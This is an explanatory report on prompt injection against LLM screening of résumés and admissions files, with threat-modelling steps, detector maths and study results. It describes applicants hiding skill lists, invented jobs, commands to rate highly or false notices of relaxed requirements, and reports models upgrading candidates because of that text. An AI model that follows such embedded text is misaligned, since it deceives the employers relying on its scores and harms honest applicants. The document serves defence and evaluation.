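# Security risks of relying on language models for high-stakes decisions when inputs are not trusted

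## How a submitted document can change a model's decision

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on text that produce text in reply to a written prompt. Employers use them to rank job applicants, and schools, journals and clinics use them to score or sort essays, manuscripts and medical documents. These documents are untrusted input because the people who write them have a stake in the decision. A writer can add text to a document to sway the model's output in their favour, which security researchers have called prompt injection since 2022. The added text can be hidden, so that software extracts it from the file but a person looking at the page does not see it.

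### From upload to interview

Suppose an applicant sends a résumé as a PDF to a company that screens applicants with an LLM. The decision workflow is the path from that file to the decision about the applicant, and the model is only one part of it.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines almost 200,000 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. It assumes that applicants fully control the position, font, colour and layering of text in their PDFs. Software extracts that text whether or not a person could see it, including words in the same colour as the page background, so the extracted text can differ from the visible page. According to Zhang and colleagues, screening systems typically sort the extracted text into fields such as skills and education, and often filter on keywords. Hidden words can therefore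 affect screening before an LLM scores the résumé.

Next, the program combines the applicant's text with the employer's. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) describes the usual method for grading tasks, in which a developer writes a template with named slots and the program pastes the submitted text into one of them. For hiring, the template holds the instructions and the job requirements, with a slot for the résumé. Some systems paste in a whole batch of résumés at once. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the naïve design, because an applicant can then use their résumé to discredit the other applicants as well as promote themselves.

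The model returns a score, a label or a ranking, and the employer applies a cut-off to decide who advances. A person may then look at the résumés that passed. That person normally sees the PDF page, while the model scored the text extracted from it, so hidden text can get through the whole process without anyone reading it.

### One channel for instructions and data

An LLM receives its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The employer's instructions and the applicant's text arrive in the same sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrates the consequence with a CV-scoring tool. A candidate hides a command in the CV, and the model treats the candidate's data as an instruction.

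A similar flaw arises when a website inserts a visitor's input directly into a query written in SQL, a language for querying databases. The visitor can then write part of the query and use it to read or alter the database. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sets the structure of the query before adding the visitor's input, so the database engine cannot interpret that input as a command. This works without anyone having to recognise malicious input. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find the same pattern in buffer overflows, where an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program, and in cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code in a web page. Engineers fixed these flaws too by enforcing a separation between code and data.

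That separation depends on a formal grammar, or on hardware and software that handle instructions and data differently. Ordinary English has no such separation, and an LLM processes a sentence about the applicant's last job in the same way as a sentence about how to score the applicant. David C concludes that there may never be a full fix of the kind SQL injection has, and proposes treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. On this view, engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only make the trick less likely and less damaging with an LLM, so a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of one.

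Developers label parts of a prompt as the operator's instructions or as outside material, but the labels help less than one would hope. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it. An earlier paper, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), tested nine models of the time and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a reliable one without making the models less useful. One proposal, *ASIDE* (2025), changes the architecture so that the model represents instructions and data differently from the start.

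This does not mean that every attempt succeeds. Narisetty and colleagues note that some defences inside the model keep the success rates of fixed, known attacks low. But the missing boundary makes it impossible to guarantee that an attack will fail, and the lack of a guarantee is what matters for a decision about someone's job or treatment.

### What counts as manipulation

Write f for the scoring function, J for the job description and R for the résumé, so that f(J, R) is the score. A manipulation is a changed résumé R′ for which

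f(J, R′) > f(J, R)

although the applicant's qualifications are the same. With a cut-off c, the outcome for that applicant changes only when f(J, R) < c ≤ f(J, R′). A large rise far below the cut-off does nothing, and a tiny one next to it can decide who gets the interview.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the defender's goal Judgment Integrity. A decision has this property if it stays the same under every change to the untrusted data that is irrelevant to the task. This standard is strict enough that a model would fail it, even without an attacker, if its scores moved when an applicant reordered two paragraphs. Applying it also requires deciding which changes are irrelevant. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) count as injection any self-promotional text that adds no qualifications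 but aims to influence the model. One of the two texts they tested was a single sentence of praise. Many honest applicants write similar sentences, so an employer needs a rule on whether such praise is relevant before the formal test means much.

The notation shows J and R as separate inputs, but the model receives one string that contains both, so it can treat the applicant's text as part of J. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of attack. Hidden text that relaxed the job's requirements without changing the applicant's own record was typically the most effective.

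Manipulated documents fall into three kinds. Instruction injection gives the model a command, such as what score to assign. Data injection raises the score with hidden content that looks like evidence, such as a list of skills or a copy of the job advertisement, but contains no commands. Zhang and colleagues classed more than 90% of the manipulated résumés they detected as data injection. The third kind is a visible false claim, such as a degree the applicant never earned. This exploits no weakness specific to LLMs, since it can fool a human recruiter just as well, and a recruiter who doubts the claim can check it with the university.

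These kinds of manipulation can overlap. If an applicant hides an invented job in the document, that is both data injection and a lie. A hidden list of skills the applicant really has is not a lie, but it still adds keyword matches that human readers can't see on the page. Comparing the page with the extracted text can expose hidden content, whether it is true or false. A background check can expose false claims, but only if someone knows the claims are there.

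### Manipulation and ordinary error

Models also give bad scores when nobody has interfered. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) lists the documented faults of LLMs as judges: their scores depend on the position and order of answers, and they give higher scores to longer answers and to text they generated themselves. An attacker can exploit these faults. For example, if longer résumés score higher, an applicant who finds this out can pad theirs.

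Even without an attack, models often label the same candidate differently. Mu and colleagues had three models label the same 463 job-candidate pairs as no match, potential match or strong match. All three models gave the same label to 20.7% of the pairs. One model labelled 80.3% of candidates as potential or strong matches, while another did so for 19.9%. People did not agree much more often. Three annotators with hiring experience in software or machine learning all chose the same label for only 20 of 61 pairs.

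There is usually no correct score to compare a suspicious one with, so the formal statement compares a résumé with an earlier version of itself. For the same reason, the most telling result in Mu and colleagues' study concerns the 19 pairs that all three annotators had rejected. Without an attack, the models upgraded 5.3% of these to a potential or strong match. With an attack, they upgraded 42.2%, averaged over models and types of attack. Nineteen pairs is a small sample, but the subjectivity of hiring cannot explain the gap, because the annotators agreed on these pairs. Unlike ordinary errors, which may help or hurt any applicant, manipulation pushes scores in the direction the manipulator chose.

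### Why a decision is harder to protect than an action

Much of the research on prompt injection concerns agents, which are LLMs connected to tools that send email, move money or change records. Narisetty and colleagues describe a family of defences in which a separate program with fixed rules sits between the model and its tools and checks each action against a policy. These defences don't rely on the model to refuse. If the policy forbids payments to unknown accounts, such a payment fails even when injected text has persuaded the model to attempt it. David C likewise advises developers to use safeguards that are not LLMs to limit what a system can do.

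A résumé scorer may have no forbidden action to block. If it rates applicants from 1 to 10, an attacker might want a 9, which the system must be able to give because some applicants deserve it. A filter that blocked every 9 would block strong applicants as well as attackers.

In one redesign of a résumé assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a separate LLM with no tools read each résumé and return only fixed fields or a score, and a further step ranks the results. A résumé can then no longer interfere with another's assessment or set off harmful actions, but they acknowledge that it can still boost its own ranking. They remark that, in a simpler design with the same weakness, an applicant could get the same effect by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. This is a fair point about containing damage, but it offers an employer little comfort. A better ranking is exactly what a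 dishonest applicant wants, and a recruiter can at least question the claims in a good-looking résumé.

A false score is also hard to notice later. Hiring is normally quite imprecise, based on the evidence above, so an undeserved interview doesn't stand out the way missing money does after a fraudulent payment.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that change the result in the attacker's favour, but researchers define a change differently. Mu and colleagues counted any rise in the three-level label. Baxi and colleagues had models rank pools of ten résumés and counted any improvement in rank. Neither rate shows what share of applicants would cross a real cut-off. Both also need to be compared with a baseline, because a model whose output varies from run to run will sometimes give an unchanged résumé a better result.

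The score shift is the average change in score that a manipulation causes, or in symbols the average of f(J, R′) − f(J, R). When the output is a ranking, the equivalent measure is the average number of places gained. A manipulation can have a higher success rate for one group of candidates but a larger average gain for another. In one of Baxi and colleagues' experiments, the pool held five candidates with ten years of experience and five with five years, and one résumé at a time contained the sentence of praise. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the stronger candidates improved their rank in 59.2% of rounds and the weaker ones in 41.0%. But the weaker candidates gained 3.0 places on average, against 1.5 for the stronger ones, who started near the top and had less room to climb.

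Three further measures describe detectors, the tools that flag suspicious documents. The base rate is the share of submitted documents that are manipulated. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are manipulated, and recall is the share of manipulated documents that the detector flags. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 documents and a base rate of 1%, close to the rate Zhang and colleagues found among real résumés.

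| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

Recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The detector wrongly flags only about 2% of honest documents, which sounds excellent. But precision is 8 out of 28, or 29%, so most of the people it flags did nothing wrong. The cause is the base rate. With recall r, base rate b and false-alarm rate a (the share of honest documents flagged),

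precision = rb / (rb + a(1 − b)).

If 10% of the documents were manipulated, the same detector would have a precision of about 82%. A vendor who tests on a set in which half the documents are manipulated can therefore report a higher precision than employers will get in practice.

Existing general-purpose detectors raise false alarms and miss manipulated documents. Zhang and colleagues tested some on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 were manipulated. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100 but flagged more than 9,000 résumés, a precision of 0.9%. PromptArmor had a precision of 58.3%, but it flagged only about a dozen résumés and missed 93 of the manipulated ones.

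## Listing where untrusted text enters and who gains from changing it

Detectors built around known manipulations tend to miss new ones. But an organisation can work out where it is exposed without knowing what the next attack will look like, because its exposure depends on its own workflow and on who would want a different result. Security engineers call this threat modelling. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) says that current defences don't fully protect against prompt injection, so designers may want to assume it is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input.

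The five-step procedure produces an exposure inventory, which is a table listing the inputs, the people who can change them, and what must stay the same if they do.

### Step 1: List the decisions and what a wrong one costs

A model influences a decision most obviously through the score it gives, but also when it writes the summary a recruiter reads, sets the order in which examiners open files, or flags an essay as suspicious. Each of these needs its own line in the list because their errors cause different amounts of harm.

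An interviewer may catch an unqualified applicant who was advanced, but usually nobody reopens the file of a qualified applicant who was rejected. If the number of places is fixed, one manipulation can cause both errors, since every file that rises into the top 100 pushes another one out.

*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, guidance from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, advises developers to require human approval for high-risk actions. This suits an agent that mostly takes harmless actions and occasionally sends a payment. But a scoring model always produces the same kind of output, and any rejection could be the harmful one, so the organisation has to use its list of possible harms to decide which results a person must check.

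### Step 2: List every input and who can write to it

An input is anything that reaches the model, whether or not anyone meant to include it. Teams can find the inputs by printing the full prompt for a few real cases and tracing each part back to its origin. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the input, the preprocessing steps and the model version, which makes this tracing possible later as well.

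One file can hold text in its visible content, hidden layers, images, and metadata such as the title and author fields. A programming assignment also has code comments. If the software follows links, the owner of a linked page can change it after the deadline. NIST describes attacks in which a first passage sends the model to another page that contains the rest of the attack.

Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* gives the example of an injected prompt split across a résumé, a cover letter and a portfolio link, which takes effect only when the model reads the parts together. Checking each input separately could miss the attack, so the inventory should record which inputs the model reads together.

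When a model assesses one person's document, other people's documents can also be inputs. *When AI Is Fooled* (Milani, Franzoni and colleagues, 2025) compares teachers who upload each exam answer in a separate session with teachers who upload the whole class's answers at once. In a shared session, an instruction in one student's answer may affect other students' grades.

Past applications can also become inputs if the organisation trains the model on them. A NIST discussion draft on securing predictive AI (2026) describes a résumé-screening system that the employer updates after successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. Applicants screened by such a system contribute to the data behind its later decisions.

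For each input, the inventory records everyone who can write to it, which may be more people than the official sender. Outputs from earlier steps need the same treatment. Let W(x) be the set of people who can write to input x. If a model produces a summary y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

W(y) = W(x₁) ∪ … ∪ W(xₙ).

Anyone who can write to the inputs may be able to influence the summary. The next program in the workflow should not trust the summary more just because it came from inside the organisation. This rule is cautious, because a model that returns only "yes" or "no" passes on far less of an applicant's wording than one that writes a paragraph. It is consistent with NIST's advice to treat models as untrusted components.

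### Step 3: List the parties and what they want

Applicants want higher scores for themselves. A rival may want to lower someone else's score, but must get text into that person's assessment, for example through a shared prompt, a web page that anyone can edit, or a reference letter. A rival who can't do that can still gain by raising their own score, so rivals are often applicants too.

An insider may want to help a friend or a paying client. Insiders have access to the prompt template, the cut-off and the stored scores, which applicants lack. Some parties may want to stop the system from giving useful output or extract its private instructions, rather than get a particular score, and NIST lists attacks of both kinds. A candidate who learned the exact scoring instructions could use them to write a better-targeted application.

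The supplier belongs on the list even if nobody suspects it of cheating. According to NIST, researchers have found ways to plant behaviour in a pre-trained model that survives a customer's further training and appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary updates matter too, because NIST warns in a draft that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive system behaves. An organisation that knows only the name of the product it bought cannot complete this row, and should ask the vendor which model the product runs and who can change that model.

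### Step 4: Record what each party can observe and practise on

An applicant who sees a score after each attempt learns much more about what works than one who submits once and gets a form rejection three months later. NIST distinguishes attackers who see a model's scores from those who see only its final label, and reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. That figure comes from research on predictive classifiers, so it is only a rough guide to LLMs that score documents.

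Limiting attempts slows this kind of practice. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 interactions would take about seven days at one per minute, which leaves time to notice it. Many selection processes are much stricter and allow only one application a year. But OWASP adds that the limit does not help if the attacker can use the same model, or a similar one, elsewhere. An applicant who can buy access to the employer's screening tool can practice without limit, whatever the employer's own portal allows. Attackers without the same tool can still develop an attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the real one.

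The inventory should note whether outsiders can buy or try the tool, whether they can identify the underlying model, and whether the criteria are public. It should also account for people who pool what they learn, such as an application consultant who sees the outcomes of fifty clients.

Limited access does not make an attack unlikely. The student in Milani and colleagues' scenario sits the exam offline and never sees the teacher's model answer, but the attack requires only copying and pasting text and changing its colour. The researchers tuned their injected text in preliminary tests, and a real student could use wording that someone else had already tested.

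Attackers outside the laboratory also use simple methods. NIST recounts a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 attempts to fool it. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research papers.

### Step 5: State what must not change the decision

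The final step turns Judgment Integrity into a requirement for the whole workflow. Let x be everything the model receives about one person, and let x′ be a version that differs only in ways irrelevant to the criteria. If D is the decision, the requirement is D(x′) = D(x). An LLM can give different answers to identical input, so a usable version compares probabilities over repeated runs:

|Pr[D(x′) = advance] − Pr[D(x) = advance]| ≤ ε

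Here ε is a small tolerance that the organisation chooses before it tests anything.

A tester can check this without knowing how an attack works. The tester makes a change that should not matter, such as removing the metadata or adding a paragraph about the weather. If the decision changes, the workflow has failed. In an example from NIST, a chatbot refused a request that contained a forbidden word but answered when the user drew the word with keyboard characters. The two requests meant the same thing, so the chatbot should have treated them the same, and someone could have written that requirement before anyone thought of drawing the word.

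LatticeFlow AI's commercial test *Candidate Screening Cyber Security* adds adversarial content to an applicant's documents and checks whether the rating for a job requirement rises from "no match" to "unknown" or "match", or from "unknown" to "match". It counts only changes that favour the applicant, so it suits cases where the applicant is the attacker. A test for sabotage by a rival would also have to count changes that lower the rating.

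Invariance tests can reveal failures in a workflow, but passing them doesn't show that it is safe, because testers can try only a few of the countless possible irrelevant changes and an attacker needs only one that works. A useless model that gives every applicant a 5 would also pass. The organisation therefore also needs to require that relevant changes, such as removing a necessary qualification, change the decision.

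The harder problem is deciding what is relevant. Reasonable selectors will disagree about whether polished prose is relevant to an engineering degree, or whether it matters that a referee is famous, and they can't settle this with the formula. They should write their rules down before seeing any test results, since it is tempting to call a change relevant once the model has reacted to it. Where they cannot agree, they can learn little about security from a changed score.

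Hidden text needs a separate rule. A concealed list of real skills is relevant, so a rule about content alone would let it count. An organisation can exclude it by accepting as evidence only what a human reader sees on the page. The requirement does not cover a visible lie about a degree, because degrees are relevant.

### How far OWASP and NIST guidance fits scoring

OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although relatively few incidents were recorded. The low count is little reassurance for anyone who runs a scoring workflow, because few undeserved scores would ever reach an incident database.

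The new edition of the OWASP list emphasizes agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that third place goes to excessive agency, a category about what AI systems can do with the access they have. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises security teams to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to enforce limits on what it can access, decide and do. That assumption also applies to scoring, but the limits on access apply less well because a résumé scorer may have no tools or permissions to restrict.

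NIST's discussion draft is closer to the problem because résumé screening is one of its two use cases. It recommends that developers keep their threat model current from development to deployment, including when a vendor supplies the system. It also recommends scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. An organisation can adopt that schedule for the tests in step 5.

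Other controls proposed in the draft fit poorly. One restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This can work for a transcript that comes straight from a school, but every résumé comes from someone with an interest in the result. Another uses software to check incoming data for system commands, as with SQL injection. That check would miss data injection, which accounted for most of the manipulated résumés that Zhang and colleagues found.

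The draft covers predictive AI, and NIST plans a separate volume for LLMs. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no draft of that volume in October 2026.

### A university admissions example

Suppose a university receives 6,000 applications for 500 places. Each contains an essay, a transcript and two references. An LLM scores every file against published criteria and writes a half-page summary of each. Admissions staff read the 1,500 highest-scoring files, starting with the summaries.

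The model influences who gets a human reader and what that reader sees first. Applicants ranked below 1,500th get no reader, so a score that wrongly puts someone there is final. Lifting a weak file from below that cutoff to 1,400th place wastes some of a reader's time and pushes the applicant in 1,500th place below it.

The inventory includes some writers the university may not have considered. Applicants upload their own transcripts, and schools send official copies only after an offer, so an applicant can alter the transcript that the model scores. Applicants also enter their referees' email addresses, and may be able to write their own letters unless someone confirms that each address belongs to the referee. A genuine teacher might favour one of several students they recommend for the same places.

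Each applicant sees only one result, months later, but can practise on a public model using the published criteria. A school sees all its students' results every year.

The admissions committee then has to say what is irrelevant. It agrees to disregard anything invisible on the page and the length of a reference. Its members disagree about fluent prose, because writing well is one of the criteria but some applicants pay consultants to polish their essays. Until they settle that, the committee leaves changes of style out of the tests. The table shows the completed inventory.

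| Input | Who can write to it | Who gains, and how | What they can observe or practise on | The decision must not change when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, visible text | Applicant, paid consultant | Applicant gets a higher score | One result a year; unlimited practice on a public model; a consultant sees many results | someone adds a sentence unrelated to the criteria |
| Essay, hidden text and metadata | Applicant, paid consultant | Applicant gets a higher score unseen by readers | As for the visible text | someone adds or removes anything a reader cannot see |
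| Transcript | Applicant, until the official copy arrives | Applicant gets a higher score | One result a year; practice on a public model | the layout changes but the courses and grades do not |
| Reference from a teacher | Teacher; applicant, if the email address is false | Applicant rises, or the teacher's less favoured student falls | School sees its students' results every year | the letter gets longer without adding evidence |
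| Reference from an employer | Employer; applicant, if the email address is false | Applicant gets a higher score | Employer usually sees no result | the letter gets longer without adding evidence |
| Other files in the same prompt | Other applicants and their referees | A rival rises or pushes this applicant down | One result a year; practice with invented batches | the university scores this file alongside different ones |
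| Summary written by the model | Everyone listed above, indirectly | Applicant gets a more favourable human reading | Applicants never see it, but can generate similar ones | any of the irrelevant changes above occurs in the file |
| Prompt, cut-off and stored scores | Admissions and IT staff | An insider helps or harms a chosen applicant | Staff see scores and can rerun files | a different member of staff processes the file |
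| Model | Supplier | Supplier, or someone inside it, favours files with a chosen trigger | Supplier can test without limit and may see every file | the file gains or loses a phrase unrelated to the criteria |

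## Manipulated résumés in hiring

Some researchers have counted hidden text in real résumés, and others have measured how often such text changes a model's rating. These studies used different résumés and systems, so combining their results takes some guesswork. The practical effect also depends on how many employers let a model do the first screening and whether anyone reads the applications it ranks low.

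### How far employers rely on AI screening

Survey estimates of AI use in hiring vary widely, largely because they cover different uses. SHRM, a US association for human resources (HR) staff, surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, which includes scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements as well as judging applicants. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 survey of 1,000 hiring managers by the résumé-building company Resume Genius. Of those managers, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications. CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) gives a higher figure for July, again for use in at least one stage of hiring.

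The 35% is the most relevant of these numbers. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, cites a much higher World Economic Forum figure: "roughly 90%" of employers filter or rank résumés with AI. That figure may include keyword filters that predate LLMs. Since "AI" can mean either keyword filters or LLMs, LLM screening is probably rarer than any of these surveys suggests.

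The share of applicants screened by AI may be higher than the share of employers that screen with it, because large employers tend to receive more applications and are more likely to use AI. In SHRM's survey, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

There is less evidence on whether a person looks at the applicants whom the software rejects. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. The figure comes from MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, an online survey of 1,000 US HR employees by another résumé company. The figure doesn't show how many applicants each employer rejects this way, or on what grounds. A company could answer yes whether its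 software turns away people without a work permit or rejects everyone below a model's cut-off. In a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse, reported by HR Dive, only 21% of respondents were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates.

Employers may also overestimate their own involvement in hiring decisions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been examining automated decisions in recruitment. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the ICO concluded that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, when in practice the tools were making them without meaningful human involvement. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports more cautiously that many employers are "likely to be relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process. An employer's belief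 that a recruiter makes the decisions is therefore weak evidence that anyone reads the rejected applications.

### Hidden text in real résumés

The best count of manipulated résumés comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 196,682 résumés from hireEZ. These came from hireEZ's product for matching candidates to jobs and from applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and sort applications. The study's detector for hidden text flagged 2,030 of the résumés.

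| | Candidate-matching product | Applicant tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Change over time | About 1.5% at the start, about 1.0% by late 2025 | 0.6–0.8% in 2019–2023, about 1.2% in 2024, 0.67% in late 2025 |
| Data injection, as a share of those flagged | 90.5% | 95.7% |

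The rate in the longer series rose sharply in 2024 and then fell back to its earlier range. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise, and that applicants later became more careful as employers learned of the tactic. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tests neither.

Reports that the practice is spreading quickly use a different measure. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article from Duke University, reports that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The study's monthly estimates for the candidate-matching product, which multiply the flagged share by the known volume of résumés, also rise over this period, but the share fell by about a third. If the sevenfold figure refers to these monthly counts, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The growth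 therefore seems to come mainly from hireEZ handling more résumés. A typical applicant was no more likely to hide text in November 2025 than in July 2024, although a company that reviews every flagged file still has more work.

Despite the large sample, it seems safer to treat the 1% figure as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. From manual checks, the researchers estimate that 86% of the résumés their detector flagged were really manipulated. If that rate held in both datasets, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés were manipulated. They still call 1% a conservative lower bound, because the detector may also miss cases. To check for missed cases, they read 100 of the 61,151 résumés that two detectors had both passed as clean, and found no hidden text. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if 3% of those résumés (about 1,800, twice as many as the two detectors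 flagged) contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

Greenhouse, which handles about 300 million applications a year, estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, according to The Star. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup told the same reporters that it finds hidden text in around 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. The 10% rate covers only résumés scanned with one new system, and ManpowerGroup's Max Leaming told The Independent that the share across all its résumés is probably a "single digit percentage".

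Fortune (2025) reports that 41% of US job seekers in a Greenhouse survey admitted to using prompt injections or hidden text to get past AI filters, but Greenhouse's own estimate is that only 1% of résumés contain them. If these people apply for jobs about as often as everyone else, both figures can be right only if each of them hides text in about one application in forty. Many respondents may have meant something milder, such as copying keywords from the advertisement into the visible page. An employer estimating the base rate for a detector should rely on the résumé counts.

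### What applicants hide, and who they are

Applicants in both hireEZ datasets most often hide lists of skills. Others hide descriptions of past jobs, degrees and certificates, or requirements copied word for word from the job posting. Instruction injection, in which the hidden text gives the model commands, is rare. The percentages in the table imply about 140 cases in nearly 200,000 résumés, or one in 1,400. Around 60% of these combined several known techniques, and about 28% were simple requests. Zhang and colleagues found no text optimised by computer against a particular model, although much academic research is about such attacks.

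The candidate-matching data is more recent and had a higher share of commands, which the researchers see as a sign that commands may become more common. But the two datasets come from different sources, so the comparison alone can't show a trend.

Much of this hidden text may not be aimed at LLMs. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, when the typical target was a keyword search, and the rate in late 2025 was no higher than it was then. Fortune (2024) describes white text as an old trick that had resurfaced. It quotes Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of ManpowerGroup, who thought the trick works but might explain only 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés. Some applicants may not know their résumé contains hidden text. Tianlong Chen, a co-author of the hireEZ study, told Kingery that they may have used a template that already included it.

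Differences between groups of applicants are small. In the candidate-matching data, the rate was 1.26% for people with a master's degree and 1.07% for those with a bachelor's, and the longer series shows a similar gap. People with doctorates had the lowest rates, at just under 0.6%, but these figures are based on seven flagged résumés in one dataset and five in the other. Entry-level and executive candidates had above-average rates in both datasets, and managers had the lowest. Applicants in Asia and Europe had somewhat higher rates than those in North America.

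Technology had by far the most flagged résumés of any industry because it had so many applicants, but its rate was close to average. Entertainment and real estate had higher rates, but each rate was based on at most 13 flagged résumés. Among job functions, marketing and project management had above-average rates in both datasets.

The group rates would not help an employer decide whom to suspect. Even among candidates with 15 to 20 years of experience, who had the highest rate of any experience group in the candidate-matching data, the detector flagged only 1.40% of résumés. Zhang and colleagues warn against using these rates to prejudge individuals.

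The study also leaves out visible manipulation. A search for hidden text won't find the kind of self-promotional sentence that Baxi and colleagues tested if an applicant adds it in ordinary black type. The study also doesn't show whether the hidden text worked, because the résumés came without any record of who advanced. The researchers chose not to try attacks on live hiring systems because they might have harmed real applicants.

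### How often hidden text changes a rating

Mu and colleagues measured success in a laboratory setting. They collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings from 14 professional fields, and used a text-similarity model to match each profile with up to five suitable jobs. They then tested attacks on 150 randomly chosen pairs. Each attack added one of four kinds of content:

- a command to rate the candidate highly
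- an invented job that fits the posting
- keywords taken from the posting
- a false notice that the employer has relaxed the requirements

They made 16 combinations by putting each of the four kinds in four positions: the beginning of the profile's "About" section, the end of that section, fields such as name or location, and the end of the whole document.

An attack succeeded if it raised the label the model assigned on a three-level scale, for example from "no match" to "potential match". The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded for each kind of content, averaged over the four positions, with no added defence. Some models appear twice because they can do more or less step-by-step reasoning before they answer.

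| Model | Command | Invented job | Keywords | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 23.3 | 32.8 | 14.3 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, without reasoning | 32.5 | 46.2 | 22.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B distilled version) | 29.9 | 38.0 | 18.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT OSS 120B, low reasoning | 16.2 | 21.3 | 8.5 | 74.1 |
| GPT OSS 120B, high reasoning | 11.9 | 28.7 | 7.3 | 66.2 |
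| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 | 28.9 | 13.5 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6 | 40.0 | 6.6 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6 | 99.6 | 82.4 | 99.5 |

Hidden keywords, the closest match to what real applicants hide most often, were the least effective kind of manipulation for most models. The false notice about requirements, usually the most effective kind, matches none of the categories that Zhang and colleagues used for real résumés. Applicants may not have thought of it, or they may still be writing for the keyword filters of earlier years. In either case, the low success of hidden keywords does not indicate how well a better-informed applicant could do.

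With minimal reasoning, every kind of attack on GPT-5 mini succeeded more than 90% of the time, but with high reasoning the rates fell to between 9% and 38%. More reasoning also made Qwen3 less vulnerable to all four kinds of attack, though the improvement was smaller, and it made GPT OSS more vulnerable to invented jobs. Reasoning takes extra time and money, so vendors have a motive to reduce it, and an employer who knows only the model's name may not know which setting the product uses. Mu and colleagues suggest that safety training explains the high attack success rates for the GPT-5 models, but they tested the full GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, which could explain its results just as well.

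The most dangerous position differed between models. Attacks in fields such as name and location had the highest success rate in six of the twelve rows, those at the end of the document in four, and those at the beginning of the "About" section in two. An employer therefore can't solve the problem by ignoring one part of the résumé.

The three-level outcome makes some models look safer than they are. A candidate the model already rates a strong match can't rise further but still counts in the total. On a larger set of pairs without attacks, the DeepSeek model rated 34.1% of candidates as strong matches. If the same share held among the 150 test pairs, its 52.9% success rate for relaxed requirements would mean about 80% of the candidates who could rise did so. Gemini rated only 1.3% as strong matches, so its success rates need almost no correction.

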